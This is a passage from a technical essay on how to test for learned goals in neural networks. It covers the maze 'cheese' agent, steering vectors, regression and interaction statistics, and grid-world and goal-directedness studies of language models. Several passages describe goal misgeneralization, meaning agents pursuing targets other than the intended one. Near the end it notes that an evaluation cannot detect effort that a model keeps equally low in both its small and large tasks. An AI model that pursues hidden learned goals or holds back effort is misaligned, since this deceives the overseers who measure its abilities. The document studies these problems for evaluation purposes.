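Langosco and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether a target is a means or an end. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Keys had become a target in their own right. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays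 in the top-right corner of the screen.

A network can have different targets at different outputs. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's value head gave its highest estimates at the wall where levels normally end, whether or not a coin was visible, but the agent ran on through the wall. A researcher who inferred the target from the value head would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

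Experiments help less with Rajcic and Søgaard's externalist objection that what a goal is about depends partly on the environment. In one of their examples, an astronomer explains to an astronaut heading for the Evening Star that she is really on her way to Venus.

Suppose that two networks with identical weights each control a mouse in a maze. One operates in mazes where yellow patches mark cheese, and the other in mazes where they mark coins. An observer would say that one seeks cheese and the other seeks coins, but no probe or edit could find a difference between the networks. So if "the goal" means the thing in the world, examining the network alone cannot identify it. Researchers can report both the pattern in the image that attracts the mouse and what that pattern marks in the environments they tested. The pattern is enough to predict the mouse's moves from an image. To predict whether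 the mouse will end up with cheese, researchers also need to know whether yellow still marks cheese, and they would have to check this again whenever the environment changed.

Tests can only rule out particular descriptions of a target, so researchers have to choose which alternatives are worth ruling out. For a safety researcher, the alternatives that matter are those that would lead to different behaviour in a situation the system might meet.

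### When is the goal active?

The best evidence about circumstances comes from the regression by Mini and colleagues on 5,239 mazes with a decision square. A logistic regression adds up several measurements, each with its own weight, and turns the total into a probability. Here the outcome was whether the mouse reached the cheese, and the measurements were three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
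- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

All three distances had negative weights, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when they were greater. On held-out mazes, the regression was 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so it made about 38% fewer errors.

The difficulty is that the distances are related. Cheese that is far away in a straight line usually takes many steps to reach, and the correlation between those two distances is 0.886. In a follow-up post, Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics for the project, checked how much this mattered. The standard measure is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one measurement's variation that the others can predict. Using these two distances alone, it is

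1 / (1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65,

which agrees with the values of 4.64 and 4.66 that the post gives. Statisticians often treat anything above 4 as a warning. The uncertainty in each weight is about √4.65, or 2.2, times what it would be if the distances were unrelated, and even the sign of a weight can be misleading.

Grietzer started with eleven measurements and kept the six that each beat the baseline on their own. Some weights changed sign in a regression on all six. For example, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative weight on its own but a positive one in the joint regression, which would imply that the mouse preferred cheese that was more steps from the corner. The team relied on the three distances listed above because they kept their signs across 2,000 random divisions of the data. The team also ran the regression on 200 random subsets of the measurements. For these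 runs, the post reports a few sign changes for the distance between cheese and corner, while the later paper reports none for any of the three distances.

Leaving out either the number of steps or the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese barely reduces accuracy, but leaving out both reduces it to 77.3%. The mouse's distance from the cheese clearly matters, but these data are not enough to tell with much confidence whether the mouse responds to steps, to straight-line distance or to both.

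### Context-dependent or just imperfect?

Mini and colleagues take the regression as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances. The regression is good evidence that the mouse doesn't choose at random. But a mouse that pursued one goal imperfectly could also be predictable, because its failures could depend on distance.

In the simplest version, the mouse always pursues the cheese but sometimes takes a wrong step. It would then reach distant cheese less often, so the number of steps would predict success even though its goal never changed. But when the team edited mazes to lengthen only the walk to the cheese, the probability of the first move towards it reliably fell, and that probability doesn't depend on how many later moves go right. Peli Grietzer's similar edits to the straight-line distance, which are harder to make, gave mixed results.

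Chance also limits how accurately the regression can predict single runs. If the network gives the cheese route a probability of 80% at every decision square, even someone who knew that figure would predict only 80% of runs correctly. The regression's 17.6% error rate may therefore come partly from undiscovered circumstances and partly from the random draw of actions. A regression on the action probabilities would separate these two sources of error.

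A more serious alternative explanation is a single, unusual objective. Grietzer's post argues against simple time-discounting, under which only the number of steps matters, but it also suggests an objective that might explain the two strongest effects. The mouse gets a reward on every turn, and the reward is larger the closer the mouse is to the corner. Cheese adds a fixed bonus, later rewards count for less, and the mouse doesn't account for the run ending when it reaches the cheese. Of two equally long walks from the same decision square, the one that ends nearer the corner would then give more reward, so cheese near the corner would be more attractive. Grietzer doubted that such a model would fit the data in detail, but nobody seems to have checked.

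As the post acknowledges, data from decision squares can't show whether the mouse keeps the same goal throughout a maze, because they record only one choice per maze. One possible test would use a side passage that first leads away from the cheese and then doubles back to it. At the decision square, the mouse is close to the cheese in a straight line and enters the passage. Halfway along, it has fewer steps left but is further away in a straight line. A mouse with the simple time-discounting objective should continue. If the network now gives a higher probability to turning back than to continuing, its priorities depend on where the mouse is standing, and that objective can't explain its moves. An objective that also rewarded closeness to the corner might explain them, so the passage should stay at about the same distance from the corner.

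The regression is fairly strong evidence that cheese-seeking depends on circumstances, but much weaker evidence that the network has several goals.

### How far the cheese's influence reaches

The researcher who later trained probes throughout the maze network placed the cheese in the bottom-left corner of an empty 15 × 15 maze, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and compared the activations with and without the cheese at each square. In the most sensitive layer, a fully connected one near the end of the network, the cheese's effect faded when the mouse was about four diagonal squares away.

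Before the team published its results, one reader of TurnTrout's questionnaire guessed that the mouse would go to cheese within about five squares and ignore it beyond that. The guess looks accurate, but the reader had already talked to the team.

The radius may not always be four squares. The cheese was as far as possible from its training position, and the regression suggests that cheese attracts the mouse least at that distance. The maze also had no walls, so moving four squares along the diagonal takes 8 steps and covers a straight-line distance of about 5.7 squares. These two distances increase together, so this test can't show which one the network uses.

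The researcher described the change in the mouse's moves as abrupt, while Grietzer found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth. Both could be right, because if the probability of moving towards the cheese falls gradually from 60% to 40%, the most likely move changes suddenly at 50%.

### What else an edit changes

An edit to a goal can succeed and still do too much damage to be useful. One criterion in TurnTrout's questionnaire limits that damage. In mazes with a decision square, an edit must reduce how often the mouse reaches the cheese by a stated proportion, without reducing how often it reaches the corner by more than a quarter. If the mouse reached the corner 50% of the time before the edit, it must still do so at least 37.5% of the time afterwards. Readers gave probabilities for cheese reductions of 50%, 70%, 90% and 99%.

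The questionnaire excluded the trivial method of replacing a layer's activations with those from the same maze with the cheese in the top-right corner. One reader objected that this method raises the interesting problem of finding the smallest set of activations that needs replacing.

Here are three invented edits to a mouse that reaches the cheese in 40% of mazes:

| | Cheese | Corner | Neither | Result |
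|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40% | 50% | 10% | |
| Edit A | 10% | 45% | 45% | Passes at 50% and 70% |
| Edit B | 4% | 30% | 66% | Fails |
| Edit C | 10% | 78% | 12% | Passes at 50% and 70% |

Edit A reduces cheese-reaching by 75% and corner-reaching by 10%, so it passes. Edit B reduces cheese-reaching by 90% but also reduces corner-reaching by 40%, so it fails at every level.

Edits A and C get the same result but affect the mouse very differently. After edit C, the mouse mostly goes to the corner when it would previously have gone to the cheese, as we would expect if it had only stopped pursuing cheese. After edit A, it reaches neither place almost half the time. The criterion allows this because it only rules out a large fall in corner-reaching, whereas a clean edit should produce a rise. A stricter criterion would require the edited mouse to reach the corner about as often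 as an unedited mouse does in the same mazes without cheese.

Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely across 100 mazes, but they do not appear to have published a score on the questionnaire's criterion. They also found that a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which shows that an edit can be narrower than the goal it is supposed to remove. The mouse would still seek cheese placed anywhere else, so someone who tested the edit only with the cheese in its original place would greatly overestimate its effect.

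### A simple selectivity index

It is tempting to reduce the specificity of an internal part to one number. As an illustration, take the resampling test, in which activations from a second maze changed the mouse's choice in 40% of mazes when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. A simple index is

(40 − 11) / (40 + 11) ≈ 0.57.

This measure would be 1 if the channels affected the choice only through the cheese's location, and 0 if the location made no difference. It is not established, and the table below shows why it should be used with care. The top three rows use published figures, and the others use invented ones.

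| What researchers replaced and measured | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese in the same place | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels, changed choices | 40% | 11% | 0.57 |
| Eleven cheese channels, average change in action probabilities | 1.26% | 0.88% | 0.18 |
| Eleven random channels, average change in action probabilities | 0.54% | 0.60% | −0.05 |
| Weak channels, changed choices | 4% | 1.1% | 0.57 |
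| Very weak channels, changed choices | 0.5% | 0% | 1.00 |

The same eleven channels score 0.57 or 0.18 depending on how researchers measure the change in behaviour. The index also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so channels with a tenth of the influence can score just as high. The perfect score in the last row could come from a single changed choice in 200 mazes.

Even the figure of 0.57 is imprecise. With 200 mazes per condition, and treating the two sets of results as independent, its 95% range is about 0.42 to 0.71. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 11%, which is only 22 mazes.

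The index also counts only one kind of side effect, a change in the choice that doesn't depend on where the cheese is. An edit to these channels could leave the mouse unable to find the corner in cheese-free mazes without changing the index.

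## Measuring independence

Editing the cheese goal might also change how strongly the mouse seeks the corner, or how well it navigates a maze. The cheese goal is independent of the corner goal, or of the ability to navigate, if researchers can change the cheese goal without changing the other.

Independence is useful in practice because n edits that combine cleanly would give researchers at least 2^n combinations of goals to choose from, as Turner points out in *Maze solving agents*. Ten edits would give at least 1,024. If the edits interfere with each other, researchers have to test each combination separately.

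Without some independence, the claim that a network has several goals has little content. A reader of Turner's post suggested that the mouse might act as if it were maximising

x + y + 10 × [found cheese],

where x and y measure how far right and how far up it is. We can call this one objective, or we can call it a corner goal plus a cheese goal, and the mouse's moves will be the same. Talking about two goals adds something only if researchers can remove one term and leave the other. If the formula were (x + y) × [found cheese], they couldn't remove the mouse's interest in the corner without also changing what the cheese is worth.

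### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations to test whether two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. One patient may speak with great difficulty but understand most of what she hears, while another speaks fluently but understands little. Together, the two cases suggest that speaking and understanding depend partly on different things. A double dissociation between two goals requires one edit that weakens goal A but spares goal B, and another that weakens B but spares A.

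A single dissociation doesn't show that two goals are independent, because one may simply be easier to disrupt. The mouse might use the same internal map to seek the cheese and the corner, but need at least 70% of it intact to seek the cheese and only 30% to seek the corner. An edit that left 50% of the map intact would then stop the mouse from seeking the cheese without affecting corner-seeking, even though both goals rely entirely on the same map. No amount of damage to this map would stop the mouse from seeking the corner but leave it able to seek the cheese, so an edit that had this effect would rule out this explanation.

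The choice of measure also matters, because at a decision square a move towards the corner is a move away from the cheese. If a network had a single internal setting for "cheese or corner", adjusting it one way would make the mouse take less cheese, and adjusting it the other way would make the mouse reach the corner less often. Researchers who recorded only these choices might conclude that the network had two goals. It is safer to measure corner-seeking in mazes without cheese, and to measure cheese-seeking by how much more likely the mouse is to enter a side passage when it contains cheese than when it is empty.

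### A two-by-two design

To find out whether two goals affect each other, researchers also have to make both edits at once. This gives four conditions: neither edit, edit A alone, edit B alone, and both. In each condition, they read off the action probabilities at the decision square and calculate the log-odds

L = ln(P(towards cheese) / P(towards corner)).

L is zero when the two moves are equally likely and positive when the mouse favours the cheese. The interaction term is

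I = L(both) − L(A) − L(B) + L(neither).

If I is zero, edit B changes L by the same amount whether or not edit A is in place.

The numbers below are invented for a mouse that always makes one of the two moves. Edit A is meant to weaken the cheese goal, and edit B is meant to weaken the corner goal.

| Condition | Additive goals: L | Chance of cheese | Interacting goals: L | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
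| Neither edit | 1.0 | 73% | 1.0 | 73% |
| Edit A | −1.0 | 27% | −1.0 | 27% |
| Edit B | 2.0 | 88% | 2.0 | 88% |
| Both edits | 0.0 | 50% | −1.0 | 27% |
| Interaction term | 0.0 | | −1.0 | |

In the additive case, edit B raises L by 1 with or without edit A. In the interacting case, edit B raises L by 1 on its own but has no effect when combined with edit A. That could happen if edit B works by amplifying the cheese signal instead of weakening the corner goal, because edit A leaves no signal to amplify. A researcher who tested the edits only separately would not notice the interaction.

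Researchers should calculate I for each maze and then average the results. Averaging the probabilities across mazes first can produce a nonzero interaction even when I is zero in every maze.

### How the scale can create an interaction

The goals in the table are additive in log-odds, but they interact if we measure them in percentages. Edit B raises the chance of cheese by 15 points on its own, from 73% to 88%, but by 23 points after edit A, from 27% to 50%. Conversely, if the chance of cheese with both edits were 42% instead of 50%, the effects would add up in percentages, but the interaction in log-odds would be −0.33.

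Log-odds are usually the better choice because these networks compute a total for each output and then convert the totals into probabilities. The log-odds between two outputs are the difference between their totals, so if two circuits each add a fixed amount to a total, their effects add up in log-odds but not in percentages. This is only approximately true for the maze network, since some of its actions have several outputs.

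Some interactions don't depend on the scale. In the table's example of interacting goals, edit B changes the mouse's choice when made alone but has no effect after edit A, and this is true on any scale that preserves the order of the values. The same goes for an edit that makes the mouse more likely to choose cheese when made alone but less likely when combined with another edit. These interactions are more convincing than one in which an edit just has a somewhat larger effect in one condition than in the other.

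### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The closest thing to this experiment on the maze network uses two steering vectors. The cheese vector is the difference that cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is on its starting square. As the mouse moves through the maze, Mini and colleagues compute

new activations = old activations + α × vector,

with α = −1 to subtract the vector and α = +1 to add it. Other values of α made no appreciable difference.

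Peli Grietzer observed that the mouse was drawn more strongly to the top right when it could reach a square closer to the extreme top-right corner. Turner therefore edited a maze to raise the highest reachable square on the right, leaving the cheese where it was. He ran the network on both versions and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one to get the top-right vector. The idea worked on the first attempt, though Turner had given that a 30% chance and had already failed to find a second vector in January.

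A formula in the later paper reverses this subtraction and leaves the cheese out of the edited maze. This is probably a mistake, because a caption in the same paper matches Turner's description. Leaving out the cheese would matter for independence, since a vector built from one maze with cheese and one without would partly be a cheese vector.

Subtracting the cheese vector weakens cheese-seeking, but adding it has no effect. Mini and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the top-right vector, which they tested at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding it made the first move towards the corner more likely, but subtracting it didn't reduce corner-seeking.

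These results are half of a double dissociation. One edit weakens cheese-seeking and leaves the mouse heading for the top right, but no published edit weakens corner-seeking without also weakening cheese-seeking. Adding the top-right vector doesn't provide the missing half, because it strengthens corner-seeking, and at a decision square more moves towards the corner generally mean fewer towards the cheese.

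Subtracting a cheese vector also works on other networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 14 others with cheese regions of different sizes, and Turner gave an 80% probability that the subtraction would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on nearly all of them, although the result for the 2 × 2 region was ambiguous. The network trained with cheese only in the exact corner had no cheese-seeking to remove. Corner-seeking can therefore develop without cheese-seeking, but we can't infer from this whether the two are separable in a network that has both.

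One reader suggested that subtracting the top-right vector fails because the vector represents a path to the extreme top right. On this view, adding the vector creates the illusion of a path, but subtracting it does nothing if there was no path to begin with. Another reader replied that subtraction should still have an effect if the vector changed how strongly the corner attracts the mouse, and proposed trying a later layer. Turner recalled that the cheese vector had given interesting results at only one layer.

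The first suggestion is easy to test. In mazes that do have a path to the extreme top right, subtracting the vector should make the mouse less likely to go there. If the subtraction also did not affect cheese-seeking, researchers would have the missing half of the double dissociation, though perhaps only for what the mouse perceives, not what it values.

### Do the two vectors combine?

Turner describes the effects of the cheese vector and the top-right vector as "roughly additive". When he subtracted the first and added the second at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and was also more attracted to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other, though in their appendix heading they claim only that this is "sometimes" so.

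A reader of Turner's post wrote the claim as an equation. Let D(s, t) be the change in a later layer's output when researchers add s times the cheese vector and t times the top-right vector. The edits are additive if

D(s, t) = D(s, 0) + D(0, t).

This means that the interaction term is zero when measured on the later layer's output instead of the log-odds. The reader took the claim to hold approximately when s is negative, t is positive and neither is too large. Turner did find a limit on size. The action probabilities "crumble into garbage" when the coefficient is too high, although behaviour was still roughly reasonable with ten times the top-right vector.

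Nobody appears to have published the interaction term. The evidence consists mainly of maze diagrams with an arrow on each square showing the mouse's most likely direction of travel. The arrows are based on probabilities, and both edits push the mouse away from the cheese and towards the corner. If L starts at 1, the chance of cheese is 73%, and edits that lower L by 2 and 3 reduce that chance by 46 and 61 points. Together they can't reduce it by 107 points, so two edits that are perfectly additive in L would seem to interfere. A real interaction could also be invisible, because the mouse would hardly ever go to the cheese either way.

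Researchers could avoid some of these problems by changing the images instead of the activations. They would need four versions of each maze, with and without cheese, and with and without a path to the extreme top right. To calculate L in the mazes without cheese, they would use the same two moves at the same square. The interaction term would then describe how the unedited network combines the two influences, without the risk that an edit had pushed the activations outside their normal range.

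### The corner without the cheese

A later observation counts against the network having learned two separate goals. The researcher who trained probes on this network also tested it in a maze with no walls or cheese. If the mouse had a separate goal of reaching the top-right corner, it should have headed there from anywhere, but it did so clearly only near the edges and the other corners. In the central regions, its moves looked arbitrary. When the researcher put cheese in the top-right corner, the mouse headed there much more decisively, though not from every part of the maze.

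The weak pull without cheese suggests that the corner-seeking in ordinary mazes depends on something else in the image, such as the walls. The stronger pull with cheese is less informative, because the cheese was in the corner and a cheese goal alone would have drawn the mouse there.

To demonstrate an interaction, the researcher would have had to find that cheese in the top-right corner attracts the mouse more strongly, or from further away, than cheese elsewhere. The regressions on ordinary mazes suggest that it does, since cheese near the corner was more attractive even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the mouse's distance from the cheese. If the cheese goal were fully independent of the corner, the cheese's distance from the corner would not affect how strongly it attracts the mouse. The regressions are better evidence against independence than the result from the empty maze,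 which was unlike anything the network had seen in training.

### Why angles and channels don't settle it

Whether two goals are independent depends on how later layers use the activations. Two goals can therefore interact even if their vectors are at right angles or they use different channels, so measuring independence still requires running all these conditions.

Two edits at right angles can still interact. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, both starting at 0. One edit adds (1, 0) and the other adds (0, 1). If a later unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), either edit alone leaves its output at 0, but both together raise it to 1, so the entire effect on that unit comes from their interaction.

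Now suppose the edits are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), whose directions are only about 6° apart. If cheese-seeking depends on a − 10b and corner-seeking on 10b, the first edit changes only cheese-seeking and the second changes only corner-seeking, so the two are functionally independent.

We should also expect right angles by chance. The layer with the cheese vector has 32,768 activations, and two random directions in a space of that size are almost always within a degree of perpendicular.

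Channel overlap has similar problems. Two goals can use different channels but meet in a later layer, or use the same channel at different positions in its grid. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer mean "go up", "go right" and so on. They point to the cheese when it is in the training region, and often towards the top right when it isn't. Both goals evidently use these channels. But the mouse has only one set of moves, so any two goals would have to share something near the output. Overlap halfway through the network would be more interesting, though researchers would still need edits to find out whether it mattered.

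### Backup and shared circuits

Backup circuits can make two goals look more independent than they are. An edit aimed at the corner goal might also destroy one of two cheese circuits. If the other circuit is enough, the mouse will still seek cheese, and the researcher will conclude that the edit spared the cheese goal. The damage becomes visible only when a second edit removes the remaining circuit, and the two-by-two design would then show a large interaction. This could happen in the maze network, which has eleven channels that track the cheese and probably other cheese circuits.

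Shared circuits tend to make goals look less independent in a dissociation test, because an edit to the shared part weakens both. The goals may still be separate elsewhere in the network, so edits at other layers are worth trying before concluding that the goals are not independent. In the two-by-two design, the interaction term can still be zero if the shared circuit only adds up signals from the two goals. But if both edits remove the same shared circuit, the second has nothing left to remove, and the combined effect will be smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

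The interaction term can't distinguish all these cases. Researchers can narrow them down by repeating the experiment with weaker edits, which are less likely to exhaust a circuit, and by removing suspected backups in advance.

### Goals and maze-solving ability

Five readers of TurnTrout's questionnaire estimated the probability that an edit could change the mouse's goal without harming its ability to solve mazes. Their estimates were about 12%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The reader who answered 25% expected goals to be hard to separate from the network's model of the maze.

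Readers were more confident about a narrower claim, with three giving probabilities of 85% to 92% that the team could halve cheese-taking without reducing corner-reaching by more than a quarter. The reader who gave 92% gave the broader claim only 12%. These answers are compatible because an edit can pass the narrower test and still damage the mouse's navigation somewhat.

The team doesn't appear to have published an answer to the broader question, but most of its evidence is encouraging. After the team subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse generally still found its way to the top right. When Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse navigated competently to the wrong place, the middle of the larger maze.

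When Mini and colleagues edited single channels, different channels carried contradictory signals about the cheese, but the mouse could often still walk to the target. They point out that these contradictions could have seriously damaged its navigation if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was.

However, these edits may have changed only what the mouse perceived, such as where the cheese was or whether a path was open. The question is still unanswered for edits that change what the mouse values.

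Testing independence also requires a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the goal. Researchers could divide the number of steps the mouse takes to reach the square where it settles by the length of the shortest path to that square. A mouse that takes 22 steps to settle on a square 20 steps away scores 1.1, whether its goal was the cheese, the corner or something else. A mouse that wanders for 200 steps before settling there scores 10. Researchers would have to leave out runs in which the mouse barely moves, since a mouse that stays near the start can score well without solving anything. An edit that changes only the goal should change where the mouse settles and leave this ratio about the same.

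## Applying the tests to language models

The maze network received only a picture of the maze, so any goal it pursued must have come from training. A language model can also get a goal from its prompt. Suppose a user asks a model for a cheap flight, and the model keeps recommending one airline. The goal of finding a cheap flight came from the user, but the preference for the airline may have come from training or from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages.

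Training and the prompt also work together. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the models tend to pursue whatever target the prompt names. Under the working definition, finding a cheap flight isn't a learned goal, because that target comes from the prompt, but doing what the prompt asks could be one.

To test for a learned goal, researchers therefore need to hold the goal in the prompt fixed and vary the training. The invented figures below show how often two copies of a model recommend the airline. The copies differ in only one stage of training.

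| | Copy without the training stage | Copy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt doesn't mention the airline | 25% | 45% |
| Prompt says to favour the airline | 80% | 85% |

The 20-point difference in the top row comes from training. A researcher who tested only the trained copy with the promotional prompt would see 85% and might credit training with an effect that comes mostly from the prompt. Since no prompt is perfectly neutral, the researcher should also repeat the comparison with several wordings.

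### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest counterpart to the maze experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, grids drawn in text, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall. They prompted the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions.

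They generated 300 grids, ranging in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from completely open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each. A move counted as optimal if it lay on a shortest path. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest.

That decline could reflect limited ability, so they also tested changes that left the difficulty the same: reflecting each grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, and swapping the start with the goal. None made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. A mouse drawn to the top-right corner would have behaved very differently in a rotated maze, so the result counts against a simple directional goal such as "go right" and fits an agent that does what the prompt asks.

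The researchers then added objects that might compete with G. In one type of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another type of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

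Arghal and colleagues also report that the useless key lowered the success rate on the two-path grids from 75.5% to 71.4%. With about 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of that difference is around 6 points if we treat the runs as independent, so the drop could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the key changed the agent's route.

### Is the pull of the key a learned goal?

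Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, getting the key might be a learned goal, or at least a learned habit.

But the prompt for these grids also describes what keys do and includes an instruction, under the heading "Important", to pick up the key before trying to open the door. The model received this instruction even when the grid contained no door, and may simply have followed it where it did not apply.

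The figure of 75% also needs a baseline. In open space, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so many mistakes would be moves towards the key by chance. About 97% of the moves in these grids were optimal, so there were few mistakes to count. The two-path grids provide stronger evidence. An agent with no preference would take each path about half the time, but this agent took the path with the key in 67.3% of roughly 100 runs, which is more than three standard errors above half. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same grids without the key, so they could check how often the agent took that path anyway.

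Researchers could help separate the two explanations by rewriting the prompt to describe the key as a decoration, or to give its function to an object with an invented name, such as a "blick".

| Object in the prompt | Expected if the pull comes from the prompt | Expected if it comes from training |
|---|---|---|
| A key that opens doors | Pull | Pull |
| A key with no function | No pull | Pull |
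| A blick that opens doors | Pull | No pull |

If both contributed, the pull would be weaker in the last two rows than in the first. To find out which stage of training produced a learned pull, researchers would still have to compare earlier versions of the model. They could measure the pull's strength by moving the key further from the shortest path until the agent stopped fetching it.

### Decoding the model's map

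Arghal and colleagues next looked for a map of the grid in the model's activations. They recorded activations at three tokens just before the model began to reason and three just after it finished. Their probes took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map.

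On 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. However, the linear probe was bound to do badly. As they describe its inputs, its score for "this square is the goal" has the form

score = w · activations + ax + by + constant,

where x and y are the coordinates of the square, and training fixes w, a and b for all grids. The activations therefore add the same amount to the score of every square in a grid. They can't raise the score of one square relative to another, so the probe couldn't follow the goal around even if the activations encoded its coordinates in the simplest possible way.

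A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates from the activations alone. When the probes had to predict only the distance to the goal, the linear probe did nearly as well as the non-linear one. Before reasoning, their average errors were 3.4 and 3.2 steps, respectively.

The decoded maps were blurry, with the non-linear probe often labelling several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess was still less than two steps from the real goal on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. That decoder was much worse at predicting longer plans, and its best score for five moves in a row was 7.3%.

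### Mistaken moves or mistaken maps?

A decoded map can show whether a bad move was reasonable given the agent's internal representation of the grid. If that representation places the goal two squares too far left, the agent may walk efficiently to the wrong square. Arghal and colleagues therefore calculated the best moves on each decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

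This is a good approach to the problem of goals and beliefs, but 57.9% is hard to interpret on its own. Any wrong map will make some bad moves look good by chance. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by shifting the agent and the goal on the real grid in random directions, by the probe's typical error. If 50% of the bad moves looked good on these altered maps, the decoded maps would have explained very little.

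The probe also makes mistakes. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. In those cases, the model probably had better information than the probe could recover.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by choosing only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal. When they considered up to ten candidates, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But every extra candidate adds another way for a move to count as optimal, so some improvement was inevitable.

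### What patching left unproved

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers patched activations between pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only when applied to the grid tokens or to the token just before the answer. In a control where the same move was optimal in both grids, patching left the model's move unchanged in all 144 cases.

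The failures may occur because a token's activations at each layer can draw on those of earlier tokens. If researchers replace the grid's activations only at layer 15, its activations at other layers can still pass the goal's original position to later tokens.

Replacing the grid's activations at every layer closes off those routes, but is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. Replacing everything at the token before the answer is close to replacing the answer itself. The successful patches therefore show that the model's moves depend on the grid, which was not in doubt, but not which internal representation of the goal it uses. The decoded maps could still be by-products that the model doesn't use to choose moves.

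Researchers could look for the smallest set of neighbouring layers and tokens that redirects the agent. The experiments covered only three individual layers, which leaves a wide gap between testing one layer and testing all of them.

Even a successful edit of this kind might change only the model's representation of where the goal is, not the goal itself. Researchers can distinguish these effects with a test in which the agent must sometimes reach a target and sometimes avoid it. This test was impossible on the maze network but is easy with a language model, because the prompt can specify either task. To study a learned goal in the same way, rather than one set by the prompt, researchers would need a target that the model pursues even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

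### Separating effort from ability

Low accuracy on a difficult grid doesn't show whether the model was unable to do better or made little effort. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't separate these either. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead estimate a model's abilities first and then ask how fully it uses them. Their score is

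GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if the result was poor. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

Their tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it needs several to get a good estimate. The calculation has four steps:

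1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Simulate an agent that makes errors of this size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest.
3. Simulate an agent that stacks two blocks at random.
4. Give the model the whole task and compare its towers with those from both simulations.

Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and the simulation with the model's own errors averages 17 cm. If the model's real towers average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6, which means it has used its abilities to get 60% of the available improvement.

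In a second task, the model has to design two towers of nearly equal height. It receives all the measurements, so it only has to think of possible arrangements and compare them. In a third, it also has to build the towers while random actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt it. The last task combines everything, including the measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, their scores were so close to 1 that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. All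 these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method doesn't depend on which models are tested.

The method depends on the model making a full effort in the small tasks. If a model measures each block only once in both the small tasks and the large one, its estimated ability will be low, its towers will match that estimate, and it will score 1. The method can detect a drop in effort from the small tasks to the large one, but not effort that is equally low in both.

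The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and such a goal would compete with careful measuring. A low score could therefore be an indirect sign of a learned goal. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but the model then took only one. Ignorance of the better method evidently can't be the whole explanation.

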